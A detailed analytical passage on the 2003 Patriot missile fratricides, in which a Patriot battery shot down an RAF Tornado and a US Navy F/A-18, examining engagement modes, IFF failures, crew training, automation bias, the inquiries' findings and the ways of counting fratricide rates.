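There were also warning signs during the 1991 war. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Bertuccelli dates "ghosting", in which false tracks appear on operators' screens, to the same war. Since no Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in the war, the Army had no accident to investigate. Hawley believes that self-congratulation turned into complacency, and that crews came to rely on automatic mode more than its record justified.

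Defense against ballistic missiles remained central to Patriot's mission. In a 1997 manual, the U.S. Army described these missiles as "perhaps the most alarming air threat" outside Europe and expected Patriot units to deploy early to protect the ports and airfields where troops arrive. The manual also lists helicopters, drones, cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft among the threats a battery might face. The airfields that Patriot units protected would also be full of friendly aircraft.

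### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control for the air defense community at Fort Bliss, Texas, where the Army trained its air defense crews. After reading the research on how people work with automation, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He tried without success to convince the people who developed the system and its training, then wrote a paper to make the argument clearer, which he did not publish at the time.

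In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, Hawley (1994) used Patriot as an example of a weapon whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He warned that such operators react slowly when something goes wrong and lose skills they seldom use, and that the problems caused by badly designed automation often become apparent only in critical moments. He still considered computer support indispensable because there was too little time to work without it. He proposed automation that crews could adjust during a battle, and a simulator on an ordinary personal computer to test how operators and computers should divide the work.

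Hawley was making the general argument in public about nine years before the shootdowns. It is harder to establish how closely the 1992 paper anticipated them. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003. The published paper with the same title dates from 2005 and already discusses the 2003 war, so it is not evidence of what the original contained.

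The Army also had a program, MANPRINT, for catching problems in how soldiers and equipment work together. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews its assessments from the mid-1980s onward. The early ones dealt mainly with switches, screen symbols and users' questionnaire answers. Later ones were much the same, although by then the crew's job had changed from operating the system to supervising it. When tests revealed human errors, officials tended to call them training problems that could be fixed later, and most never were. Hawley, who counts himself among those he criticizes, found no discussion of supervisory control or inadequate training in any of the assessments.

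### Crews and training before 2003

Hawley argues that automation increases the training Patriot crews need, although the system's developers had assumed it would reduce it. An operator who must step in when the computer is wrong has to know how the computer reaches its conclusions, which is harder to learn than a sequence of switch actions. But after the 1991 war the Army shortened individual and crew training and staffed the consoles with less experienced people. It normally put newcomers in key positions at both the battery and the battalion, and moved them on before they became truly proficient.

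The content of the training was also a problem. Units taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, as a routine to perform quickly and correctly, with the aim of certifying crews to join the rotation. Army investigators later criticized these "rote drills" for coming at the expense of judgment. Researchers who study expertise use the term "experiosclerosis" for the resulting belief among crews that they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines. According to Bertuccelli, the console simulators did not train crews for false tracks.

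Drills of this kind are a particular problem in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that only knows the routine still has to look at each target before pressing ENGAGE, but in automatic mode the routine is to watch the computer work, which rarely gives the crew a reason to disagree. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that when little happens on a display, people cannot keep their attention on it for much more than half an hour. They also describe an "irony" of automation, that the more reliable a system is, the more harm it does when it fails, because its operators have stopped expecting failure.

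For years the Army had to keep weapons like Patriot under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that officials treated the requirement as met if a person was sitting at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice.

The most serious gap was in classification. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Its developers looked for technical solutions, but Hawley found that later software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. The Army assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors but never tested whether they could. The test results were not incorporated into training or procedures either. Hawley quotes the Patriot community's advice as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews went to war in 2003 believing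 that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

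## The British Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003

On the third night of coalition air strikes, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that their computer had labeled an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The interceptor killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The interceptor hit the aircraft at 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), so sources give either date.

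The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of an RAF board of inquiry's findings. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army investigated in parallel and shared information with the board, but classified its reports.

### A jet that could not identify itself

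The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission near Baghdad. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 IFF before engine start, and it passed. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way home the navigator checked that the IFF switches were set correctly.

The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the two crew members had no reason to use them because they did not know that anything was wrong. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) says that several radar units that tracked the raid later reported that the transponder had not worked after takeoff. If so, their data could have exposed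 the fault before the jet came within range of a Patriot.

The pilot followed the published speeds and heights for the return. He began his descent from 23,000 feet, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

### A battery with one way to recognize a friend

The Patriot battery had been in Kuwait for only a month. Its main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, and it had engaged one the day before, according to FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news site. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links.

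Flight International (2004) described the battery as operating "in autonomous mode", meaning without those links and not on automatic.

The crew had no data from other radars and no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board thought the poor links might explain the missing codes. Scott McCarthy concluded in his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which had failed on the Tornado.

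### The last three minutes

Nobody has published a log of the engagement. The British summary gives the order of events and only one duration, the minute or so the crew had to decide. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes but does not explain where the figure comes from. The table combines these figures with an estimate of the interceptor's flight time, based on the average speed of 1,000 metres per second from the earlier worked example.

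| Time before impact | Tornado | Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 minutes | Starts its descent | The computer classifies the track as an anti-radiation missile |
| Not recorded | Continues toward the base | IFF queries bring no reply |
| About a minute, timing uncertain | Continues toward the base | The crew decides whether to engage |
| Roughly 25 seconds | Continues toward the base | One interceptor leaves the launcher |
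| 0 | Breaks up at 17,938 feet | The interceptor hits about 25 km away |

A minute to decide and 25 seconds of flight leave about a minute and a half of the reported three minutes unexplained. The crew had up to 50 tracks on the screen, according to FlightGlobal, and may not have noticed the new symbol at once. The three-minute figure may also be imprecise. Sources disagree on which interceptor was used. FlightGlobal names the newer PAC-3, which destroys its target by collision, while MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the older PAC-2, which explodes near its target.

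The symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward the battery. The crew therefore believed that they were the target, and that if they waited, the missile could destroy the radar and perhaps kill them.

The crew could test that belief in a few ways. They could query the aircraft again, which the battery did, according to The Cove. They could radio the neighboring battery, though no published account says whether they tried. They could also have considered the track's speed. In the earlier worked example, a jet took three minutes to cover a distance that a missile covered in 45 seconds. If The Cove's figure is right, the supposed missile was taking a long time to arrive. Its speed would have been weaker evidence if the computer's criteria also covered slow missiles, and a crew watching 50 tracks may not have been timing one of them.

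The crew could also have checked the classification by waiting. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and their instructors had taught them to engage early.

General knowledge about the war might also have raised doubts. Iraq's air force never joined the fighting, and Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times. On the third night, though, nobody knew this would remain true.

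### Which mode, and who fired

The British summary does not state the battery's engagement mode, but its wording suggests that a person launched the missile, since it describes a crew who "launched the missile" and might have delayed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) states that the battery was in a "semi-autonomous mode" that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, adds in his later book *Army of None* that the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

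This fits the normal division of work in the control station. In course material published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and the tactical control assistant fires the missile.

The evidence for automatic mode is less direct. Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's habit of switching Patriot to automatic and assuming that nothing more was needed. After the Tornado's loss, he writes, commanders put launchers on standby so the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that batteries were already using it. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons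 testing at the Pentagon, said he expected investigators to look closely at the automatic mode.

Both accounts may be right, because Hawley and the Defense Science Board describe how the Army generally operated Patriot, while Scharre describes one battery. If the battery was on automatic only for ballistic missiles, as crews could apparently choose, that setting did not cover an anti-radiation missile. Most likely, the battery was on semi-automatic for this target and a person approved the launch. This is uncertain, partly because Scharre misdates the event to 24 March and partly because the Army's reports are secret.

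If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had a minute to veto the launch, and the lieutenant let it happen. If it was in semi-automatic mode, the crew had to act deliberately to fire, and the mode that Hawley's early studies had favored against aircraft did not prevent the accident. No source reports that the crew mistook the mode, but they did misidentify the object on the screen.

### Approval with little left to judge

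Patriot units normally needed an order from higher command to fire, but a self-defense rule let the crew shoot at an anti-radiation missile coming toward them. Their permission to fire therefore depended on what the object was, and the computer had already classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

The computer classified the track as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and the absence of an IFF reply. Before approving the shot, an operator could see the classification and the missing reply. A second IFF query could catch a garbled reply, but it could not reveal a failed transponder. The operator was therefore judging the classification by the same evidence the computer had used, and the rule of engagement required nothing further.

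The breadth of the classification criteria made this worse. Because there are many anti-radiation missiles in the world, the programmed criteria were, in the board's words, "very broad". They covered far more flight profiles than Iraq's known weapons required. Let *m* be the number of real anti-radiation missiles aimed at a battery over some period, and *f* the number of friendly aircraft that the computer mislabels as such missiles in the same period. If the computer catches every real one, the chance that a given label is correct is

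*m* ÷ (*m* + *f*).

Suppose that Iraq fires one such missile at the battery in ten nights, while 100 friendly jets descend nearby each night and one in 100 has a dead transponder. Over the ten nights, ten of these silent jets pass the battery. If the broad criteria match half of them, the system produces five false labels for every true one, so the label is correct one time in six. If narrower criteria match only one silent jet in 20, the label is correct two times in three, but the operator sees the same symbol in both cases.

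These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the crew needed to know how often the label was wrong. They had to choose between losing a radar, possibly with its crew, and destroying an aircraft with two people in it. If those harms are about equal, firing makes sense only when the label is more likely right than wrong. The radar also protected troops from ballistic missiles, which would justify firing at somewhat lower odds. But nobody had told the crew the label's error rate, and they had learned to trust it.

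The order in force that night, "weapons tight" according to The Cove, added no separate check because the computer had already labeled the track hostile. The Cove argues that commanders should adjust such orders to what a battery can see, with stricter limits for an isolated one. This seems right, because a crew with a full air picture can use outside information to overrule a wrong label, and this crew had almost no such information.

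### The British findings and the objections to them

The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Five concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, operating without links to other units, and IFF procedures. The sixth was the fault in the Tornado's IFF. The last two were airspace planning, as the return procedures did not allow for the positions of Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles, and the instructions to aircrew, which gave misleading guidance on flying without IFF.

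The board held that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but they may have mattered less than this suggests. If the power failure silenced the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The missing communications links probably mattered more. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew who knew that the two jets were returning together would have had good reason to doubt the label on the second.

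British and American officials emphasized different causes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, and listed the IFF failure among several contributing factors. US Central Command said that the transponder failure had resulted in the misidentification. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command was right in that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but transponders fail. During the same war, Coyle argued that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needs "much more restrictive rules of engagement". A senior RAF source quoted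 by FlightGlobal thought that many coalition aircraft could meet Patriot's criteria.

The board called the Patriot crew "fully trained", but noted that their training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms and Iraq's weapons. Andrew Walker, a coroner in Oxford, held the inquest on 30 and 31 October 2006, according to a list deposited with the UK Parliament (2009). He called the crew inadequately trained and criticized the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path, as reported in BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He judged the deaths "entirely avoidable". The two views of the training are compatible if the crew had met the Army's standard and the standard was too low.

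Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, offered a different explanation. He told MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together may have picked up each other's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then matched with real aircraft. The board's explanation is stronger for the Tornado because the board had the flight data and found that the jet's descent met the criteria, so interference is not needed to explain the classification.

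A comment from the website WatchAreWe.com, posted below The Cove's article, also challenges the finding on the aircraft's IFF. It alleges that engineers knew of a persistent IFF fault before the Tornado deployed and that others overruled them. The comment names no witness and reproduces no document, so it justifies little more than rechecking the maintenance records.

Most of the remedies within British control concerned the aircraft. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. The RAF also sped up installation of a new IFF system, which 40 Tornado GR4s were due to receive by the end of 2004. The board could not change Patriot's criteria, so it asked that the American investigators receive its full report and that British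 liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. Patriot commanders in the field had already begun keeping launchers on standby to get a second look before any shot.

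## The US Navy F/A-18 shot down on 2 April 2003

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Some Patriot units were by then leaving their launchers on standby, which commanders meant as a safeguard. This practice was safe only if everyone who gave orders about the launchers remembered which engagement mode the batteries were in.

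The fullest public account of the launch is by Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of both shootdowns and read documents from the Army's classified inquiries.

### How launcher status became a trigger

A Patriot missile leaves its launcher only when three conditions hold at once:

launch = eligible track AND authorization AND ready launcher.

The system launches when the last required condition is met. In semi-automatic mode, that condition is normally the operator's approval. In automatic mode, authorization is given in advance, so if the launchers are on standby, only their readiness is missing, and an order to ready them has the effect of an order to fire.

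| Engagement mode | Launcher status | Result for a track that meets the firing criteria | Effect of then ordering "ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch, even if an operator approves | Prepares the launcher |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch until an operator approves | None |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch, but the target remains eligible | The computer launches |
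| Automatic | Ready | The computer launches unless an operator stops it | None |

From the battalion's shelter, an automatic battery with its launchers on standby looks much like a semi-automatic one. Targets appear and the computer ranks them, but no missile launches. A director could work for days without seeing anything that showed which mode the battery was in.

The console layout was also unhelpful because it put the launcher switches in a separate group, as shown in the drawings that Bertuccelli studied. This grouping makes sense if launcher status only concerns equipment readiness, but after the Tornado's loss, the switches also determined when an automatic battery fired.

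The order also applied to more than the target that prompted it. A commander might recheck one track, but under the published rules a ready launcher was available for every eligible track in the queue.

### The track and the order

The battalion involved already knew that its radars could show missiles that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an incident that Riggs saw before the invasion, while reporting from inside the battalion for CBS 11, a Texas television station. Soldiers in the operations center in Kuwait were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, opened the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

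One officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks for higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had already seen similar tracks, but units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share what they knew about such anomalies, according to the Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas 2003).

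White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* on the night of the shootdown. Their route took them near the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad. Intelligence officers had predicted attacks at the gap by missiles with chemical warheads.

US Central Command later released a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the battalion "increasingly confident" in the identification.

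Riggs had left by then, but his sources identified the threatened unit as Echo Battery. They told him that the symbol looked more convincing than any earlier false track and that the computer predicted an impact on Echo's position. The battalion could order a shot without asking higher command.

A tactical director and an assistant work the consoles in a battalion's shelter, according to the Army manual *FM 44-100-2*. Hawley says the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were on automatic for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

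Two interceptors launched, and White saw them as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He reported the launches by radio and tried to evade the interceptors. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, drawing on what Navy officials had told his father, reports that they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. Riggs writes that the screens showed a destroyed missile and that the crews were euphoric until they learned what they had hit. White was 30 and had three children. Searchers recovered his body from a lake ten days after the shootdown.

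### What the director meant and what the order did

In Hawley's account, the director wanted to prepare the launchers so that the battalion could fire quickly if it chose to, and expected a person to make at least one more decision before any missile launched. The computer received only a change in launcher status. Because the target met the criteria and the mode authorized firing, the computer launched a missile. Commanders had designed the standby procedure so that the second look came before the order to go to ready, but the director was leaving the final decision until after that order.

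Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were on automatic or forgot, under pressure, what "ready" would do in that mode. Both are mode confusion, though they call for different remedies. Douglas's paper offers some support for the first explanation. It notes that soldiers generally knew little about Patriot's setup data and how the data affected the air battle, but it does not discuss the engagement mode specifically.

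Central Command's summary suggests that the director may have meant to fire. In the version NBC News quotes, the command center "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. The Washington Post paraphrased this as an order to launch two missiles. If the director did mean to fire, the order had its intended effect and the error was in identifying the target.

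Hawley's version is better supported. The words that NBC News quotes describe a change of launcher status and do not identify anyone who fired. Riggs's sources also describe an automated launch, saying that the order "cocked the gun" and that the missiles left before anyone could check whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs is not reliable on every detail, since he reports that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, not an anti-radiation missile, but he and Hawley agree that the launch was automated. The director may still have expected to fire within seconds, but the order removed the last chance to decide against it.

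### A false track or a mislabeled jet

The sources also disagree about what the crews saw. Central Command found that they mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley gave the same explanation in 2007 and again in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). In his 2017 account, however, electromagnetic interference caused the computer to report a false missile track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches its target. In that account, there was no missile for the seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

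Interference could produce such a track from a real aircraft. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, works out how the interference he suspected between neighboring batteries would do this. A radar measures distance by timing its pulse out and back. If a pulse from the neighboring radar bounces off an aircraft and arrives a ten-thousandth of a second later than the radar's own echo, the computer places a second target beyond the aircraft at an extra distance of

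300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15 km.

The false target lies in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away, so it also appears higher. For example, an aircraft 30 km away at a height of 9 km would produce a false target 45 km away at a height of 13.5 km. If the delay shortens by five microseconds per second, the false target closes on the radar 750 metres per second faster than the aircraft does. Postol calculates that, for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the false target's path closely matches that of a short-range ballistic missile. He had no access to the battery's data and calls this an informed guess.

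If he is right, the jet caused the false track, so Central Command's finding and Hawley's later account would be partly compatible. The collision could also be less of a coincidence, because a false missile that seemed to be falling toward Echo Battery would be beyond the aircraft, roughly on the line from the battery through the jet. An interceptor climbing to meet the missile might therefore pass close to the jet.

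Riggs writes that the battalion's screen showed one ballistic missile and one unknown target. These could have been the two jets, which would fit a simple misclassification better. But he also writes that the radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area, so the number of symbols is not enough to tell whether the missile symbol was a misclassified jet.

If interference caused the track, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery shows a convincing false missile on one night in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both batteries will show one on the same night about once in 10,000 nights. If the radars are interfering with each other, the errors may occur together, and two reports may be little stronger evidence than one. The operators treated the second report as confirmation, and the battalion's computer could not warn them that both reports might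 have the same cause.

False tracks were also far more common than real missiles. Riggs reports hundreds of them during the war, while NBC News counts 17 missiles fired at Kuwait. If "hundreds" means only 200, about one missile symbol in 13 was real. Crews could dismiss many of the false ones, so a symbol as convincing as this one was more likely than that to be real, but it still needed the check that the automatic launch cut off.

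### Would a simple change have prevented it?

A battalion display showing each battery's engagement mode would have helped a director who did not know that the batteries were on automatic. It would have helped less if the director knew but did not think of it in time, like the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator. A better display would have shown the consequence next to the launcher status, for example "one target waiting, will fire on ready". The batteries could have given the same warning by voice in a few seconds, provided their crews remembered their own mode.

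A different word of command would have been an even simpler safeguard. Hawley calls the status "ready", Riggs calls it "operate" and Central Command calls it "launch status". Only Central Command's term suggests that a missile might launch. But the effect of the order depended on the receiving battery's mode, and a director who wrongly believed that the batteries were on semi-automatic would have chosen the word that did not imply a launch. The rule would have had to treat every change from standby to ready as an order to fire, whatever the sender believed about the mode, and people would have had to follow it under pressure. Central Command found that the soldiers had violated proper procedures for obtaining launch status, though its summary does not describe those procedures.

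Returning the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have prevented this particular launch, because the order would only have prepared the launchers and someone would have had to press ENGAGE. The crew might well have pressed it, since the screen showed a missile coming toward them and both the battalion and another battery agreed. In the Tornado case, a person most likely approved a shot on weaker evidence.

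According to Riggs, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18 change on its screen from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. This suggests that the information on a Patriot console could expose the error, and that a person with time to check might have refused to fire. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time, though, so Echo's crew might not have done the same.

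The next day, Echo's crew held fire when 15 missile symbols appeared at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Commanders may have kept automatic mode so that a single order could let the computer engage a whole salvo. But the standby procedure also delayed any launch until someone gave that order. After White's death, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that it had the same operational effect as standby "but without the downside".

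Patriot had a delay before launch, the operator override time, but it may have offered no protection here. If this target joined the queue while the launchers were on standby, the delay could have expired before the director spoke. To help, a delay would have had to start when the launchers changed to ready.

A ten-second delay might have been long enough to call up the track's speed, but it would have taken half of the 20 seconds available in the earlier worked example. An Army briefing slide that Postol reproduces allows three to four minutes from the launch to the impact of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile, but the defenders don't have a good track for about the first minute. A delay would have worked best with an alarm and a visible countdown. These would have warned a director who expected nothing to happen that the battery was about to fire, in time to return the launchers to standby.

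Of these changes, requiring explicit consent for each shot protects best against mode confusion because it does not depend on anyone remembering the mode. But it would not have protected White without a check of the flight data, because the crew believed it was firing at a missile.

### The dispute over the reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general officer for not terminating the engagement. According to Hawley, the board decided that there was enough evidence at the time to terminate it after the missiles had launched.

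Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overestimate how clear the signs were beforehand. In his view, the crews had acted on their training and the trust in the system that came with it.

The timing supports Hawley. If the interceptors reached the jet in less than 10 seconds, the director had no more time than that to notice an unexpected launch, realize that the track was false and have the interceptors destroyed. The board would have had a stronger case about the period before the order, when someone could have checked the flight data, as Alpha Battery's officers did. But a director who thought that "ready" was only a preparatory step had reason to believe there would still be time to check.

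Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the engagement accurately. The board may have had testimony and data from other units, but judging what a director should have seen within a few seconds requires a good record of what was on the screen.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the command had decided "no disciplinary action was warranted", which suggests that it did not follow the board's recommendation. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished. He told Riggs that the Army should have warned pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

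The released summary, as The Washington Post and NBC News describe it, differs from Hawley's account mainly by omission. It covers the mistaken reports, the operators' growing confidence and the violated procedures, but does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet or how the engagement mode caused an order about launchers to result in a launch. From the summary alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that people mistook a plane for a missile and decided to shoot it down.

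The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), issued with the findings, expressed regret for the deaths and reported that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It described satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to classify and match tracks more accurately. Those changes addressed the false picture on the screens, but the statement did not mention automatic mode or launcher status.

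## What the inquiries found and what changed in Patriot after 2003

Unlike the Army's public statement, two groups that had studied the shootdowns gave great weight to Patriot's automatic operation. They were a Defense Science Board task force and the Army Research Laboratory team led by Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares.

### What each inquiry blamed

The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard briefings from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and the manufacturers. Its full report is classified, but the Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary. The task force judged Patriot's defense against missiles a "substantial success". It attributed the friendly-fire incidents to complex chains of failures. There was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but the task force did identify some shortfalls.

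The Mode 4 IFF query had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, airborne warning aircraft and Aegis ships lacked a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and crews were trained to trust the software.

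The task force thought that such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot was assigned only to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and had no assigned role against aircraft.

The laboratory's study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss. According to Hawley, Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The boards of inquiry had already examined what each operator did, and Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable.

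Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley describes a chain of causes that began decades earlier, when designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Limited training and experience then left crews prone to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. For this reason the team was reluctant to blame the crews. The Army's board of inquiry was harsher about their preparation and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

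The Defense Science Board gave priority to transponders and data links, while the laboratory gave priority to people. The two shootdowns help somewhat in judging between these priorities. A reliable IFF system would have saved the Tornado. It might not have saved White, because if interference had created a false missile track some distance from his jet, the jet's correct reply would not have been attached to that track. Better-prepared crews might have questioned both labels, but the Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria, and even a skilled operator would have had little reason to doubt the label without outside information. Shared awareness is probably more relevant to both cases than anything else on either list, since other radars had data that could have contradicted the symbol on the screen.

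The two groups agreed on the operators' role. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reproduces two unclassified recommendations from the Board's full report. One was to move Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and the other was to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### What "autonomous fire units" meant

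An earlier Army briefing seems at first to go further. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that a briefing by the Army Center for Lessons Learned recommended that crews operate the systems manually, not on automatic. The quotation the article offers in support is "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units."

But in Army usage "autonomous" describes a battery that has lost communications, and the rest of the briefing fits that meaning. It describes communications as "a choke point", notes that some units did not continuously receive the shared air picture, and calls for "robust communications". The sentence is therefore most likely advice to keep batteries connected. The reporter may have seen another slide that recommended manual operation, but the article doesn't quote one.

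The two readings lead to different orders. The batteries involved in White's death were connected to their battalion and on automatic, while the battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated and most likely on semi-automatic. A commander who acted on the Army's meaning would have dealt only with the Tornado battery's situation, and one who relied on the press version would have dealt only with the situation of the batteries in White's case.

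The briefing agreed with Hawley's criticism of crews. It said that for 12 years the officers who control Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that their skill at keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". It also rated electronic identification unreliable and urged more use of procedures, such as safe areas set aside for friendly aircraft.

### The jet that fired on a Patriot battery

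Friendly fire also went the other way during the war, when an American F-16 attacked one of the Patriot batteries. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

Government Executive reports that the crew had left the battery running automatically so they could take cover, and that its radar then marked the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody could correct the error. The published accounts do not explain why the battery did not launch. Perhaps its launchers were on standby, or its weapons control status prohibited firing.

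When a radar tracks an aircraft, the pilot cannot tell whether a person or a computer will make the next decision, or whether the launchers can fire at all. Pilots therefore had to guess the mode too, and this one treated the radar as hostile.

### One in 20,000, or 18 percent

Patriot's record in the war looks very good or very bad depending on what one divides by.

| Two wrongful shots as a share of | Total | Rate |
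|---|---|---|
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,500 |
| Chances to mistake a friendly aircraft, if all 60 batteries saw every flight | 2.46 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18 percent |

The middle row shows how the Defense Science Board could have counted "millions" of possible observations, though no battery saw every flight. The Board argued that even a very rare failure will occur when there are so many opportunities. The first row is the most useful to pilots, but it understates the risk because many sorties never came near a Patriot. If only a quarter did, the rate was about 1 in 5,000.

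Vane focused on the last row, the fratricide rate, which he called unacceptable. That rate is the right starting point for a commander deciding how far to trust a battery's decision to fire, but it depends on how many real missiles there were. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, with the same friendly traffic and the same two errors, the rate would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent, rather than 18 percent. Two errors in 11 is also a small sample, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent.

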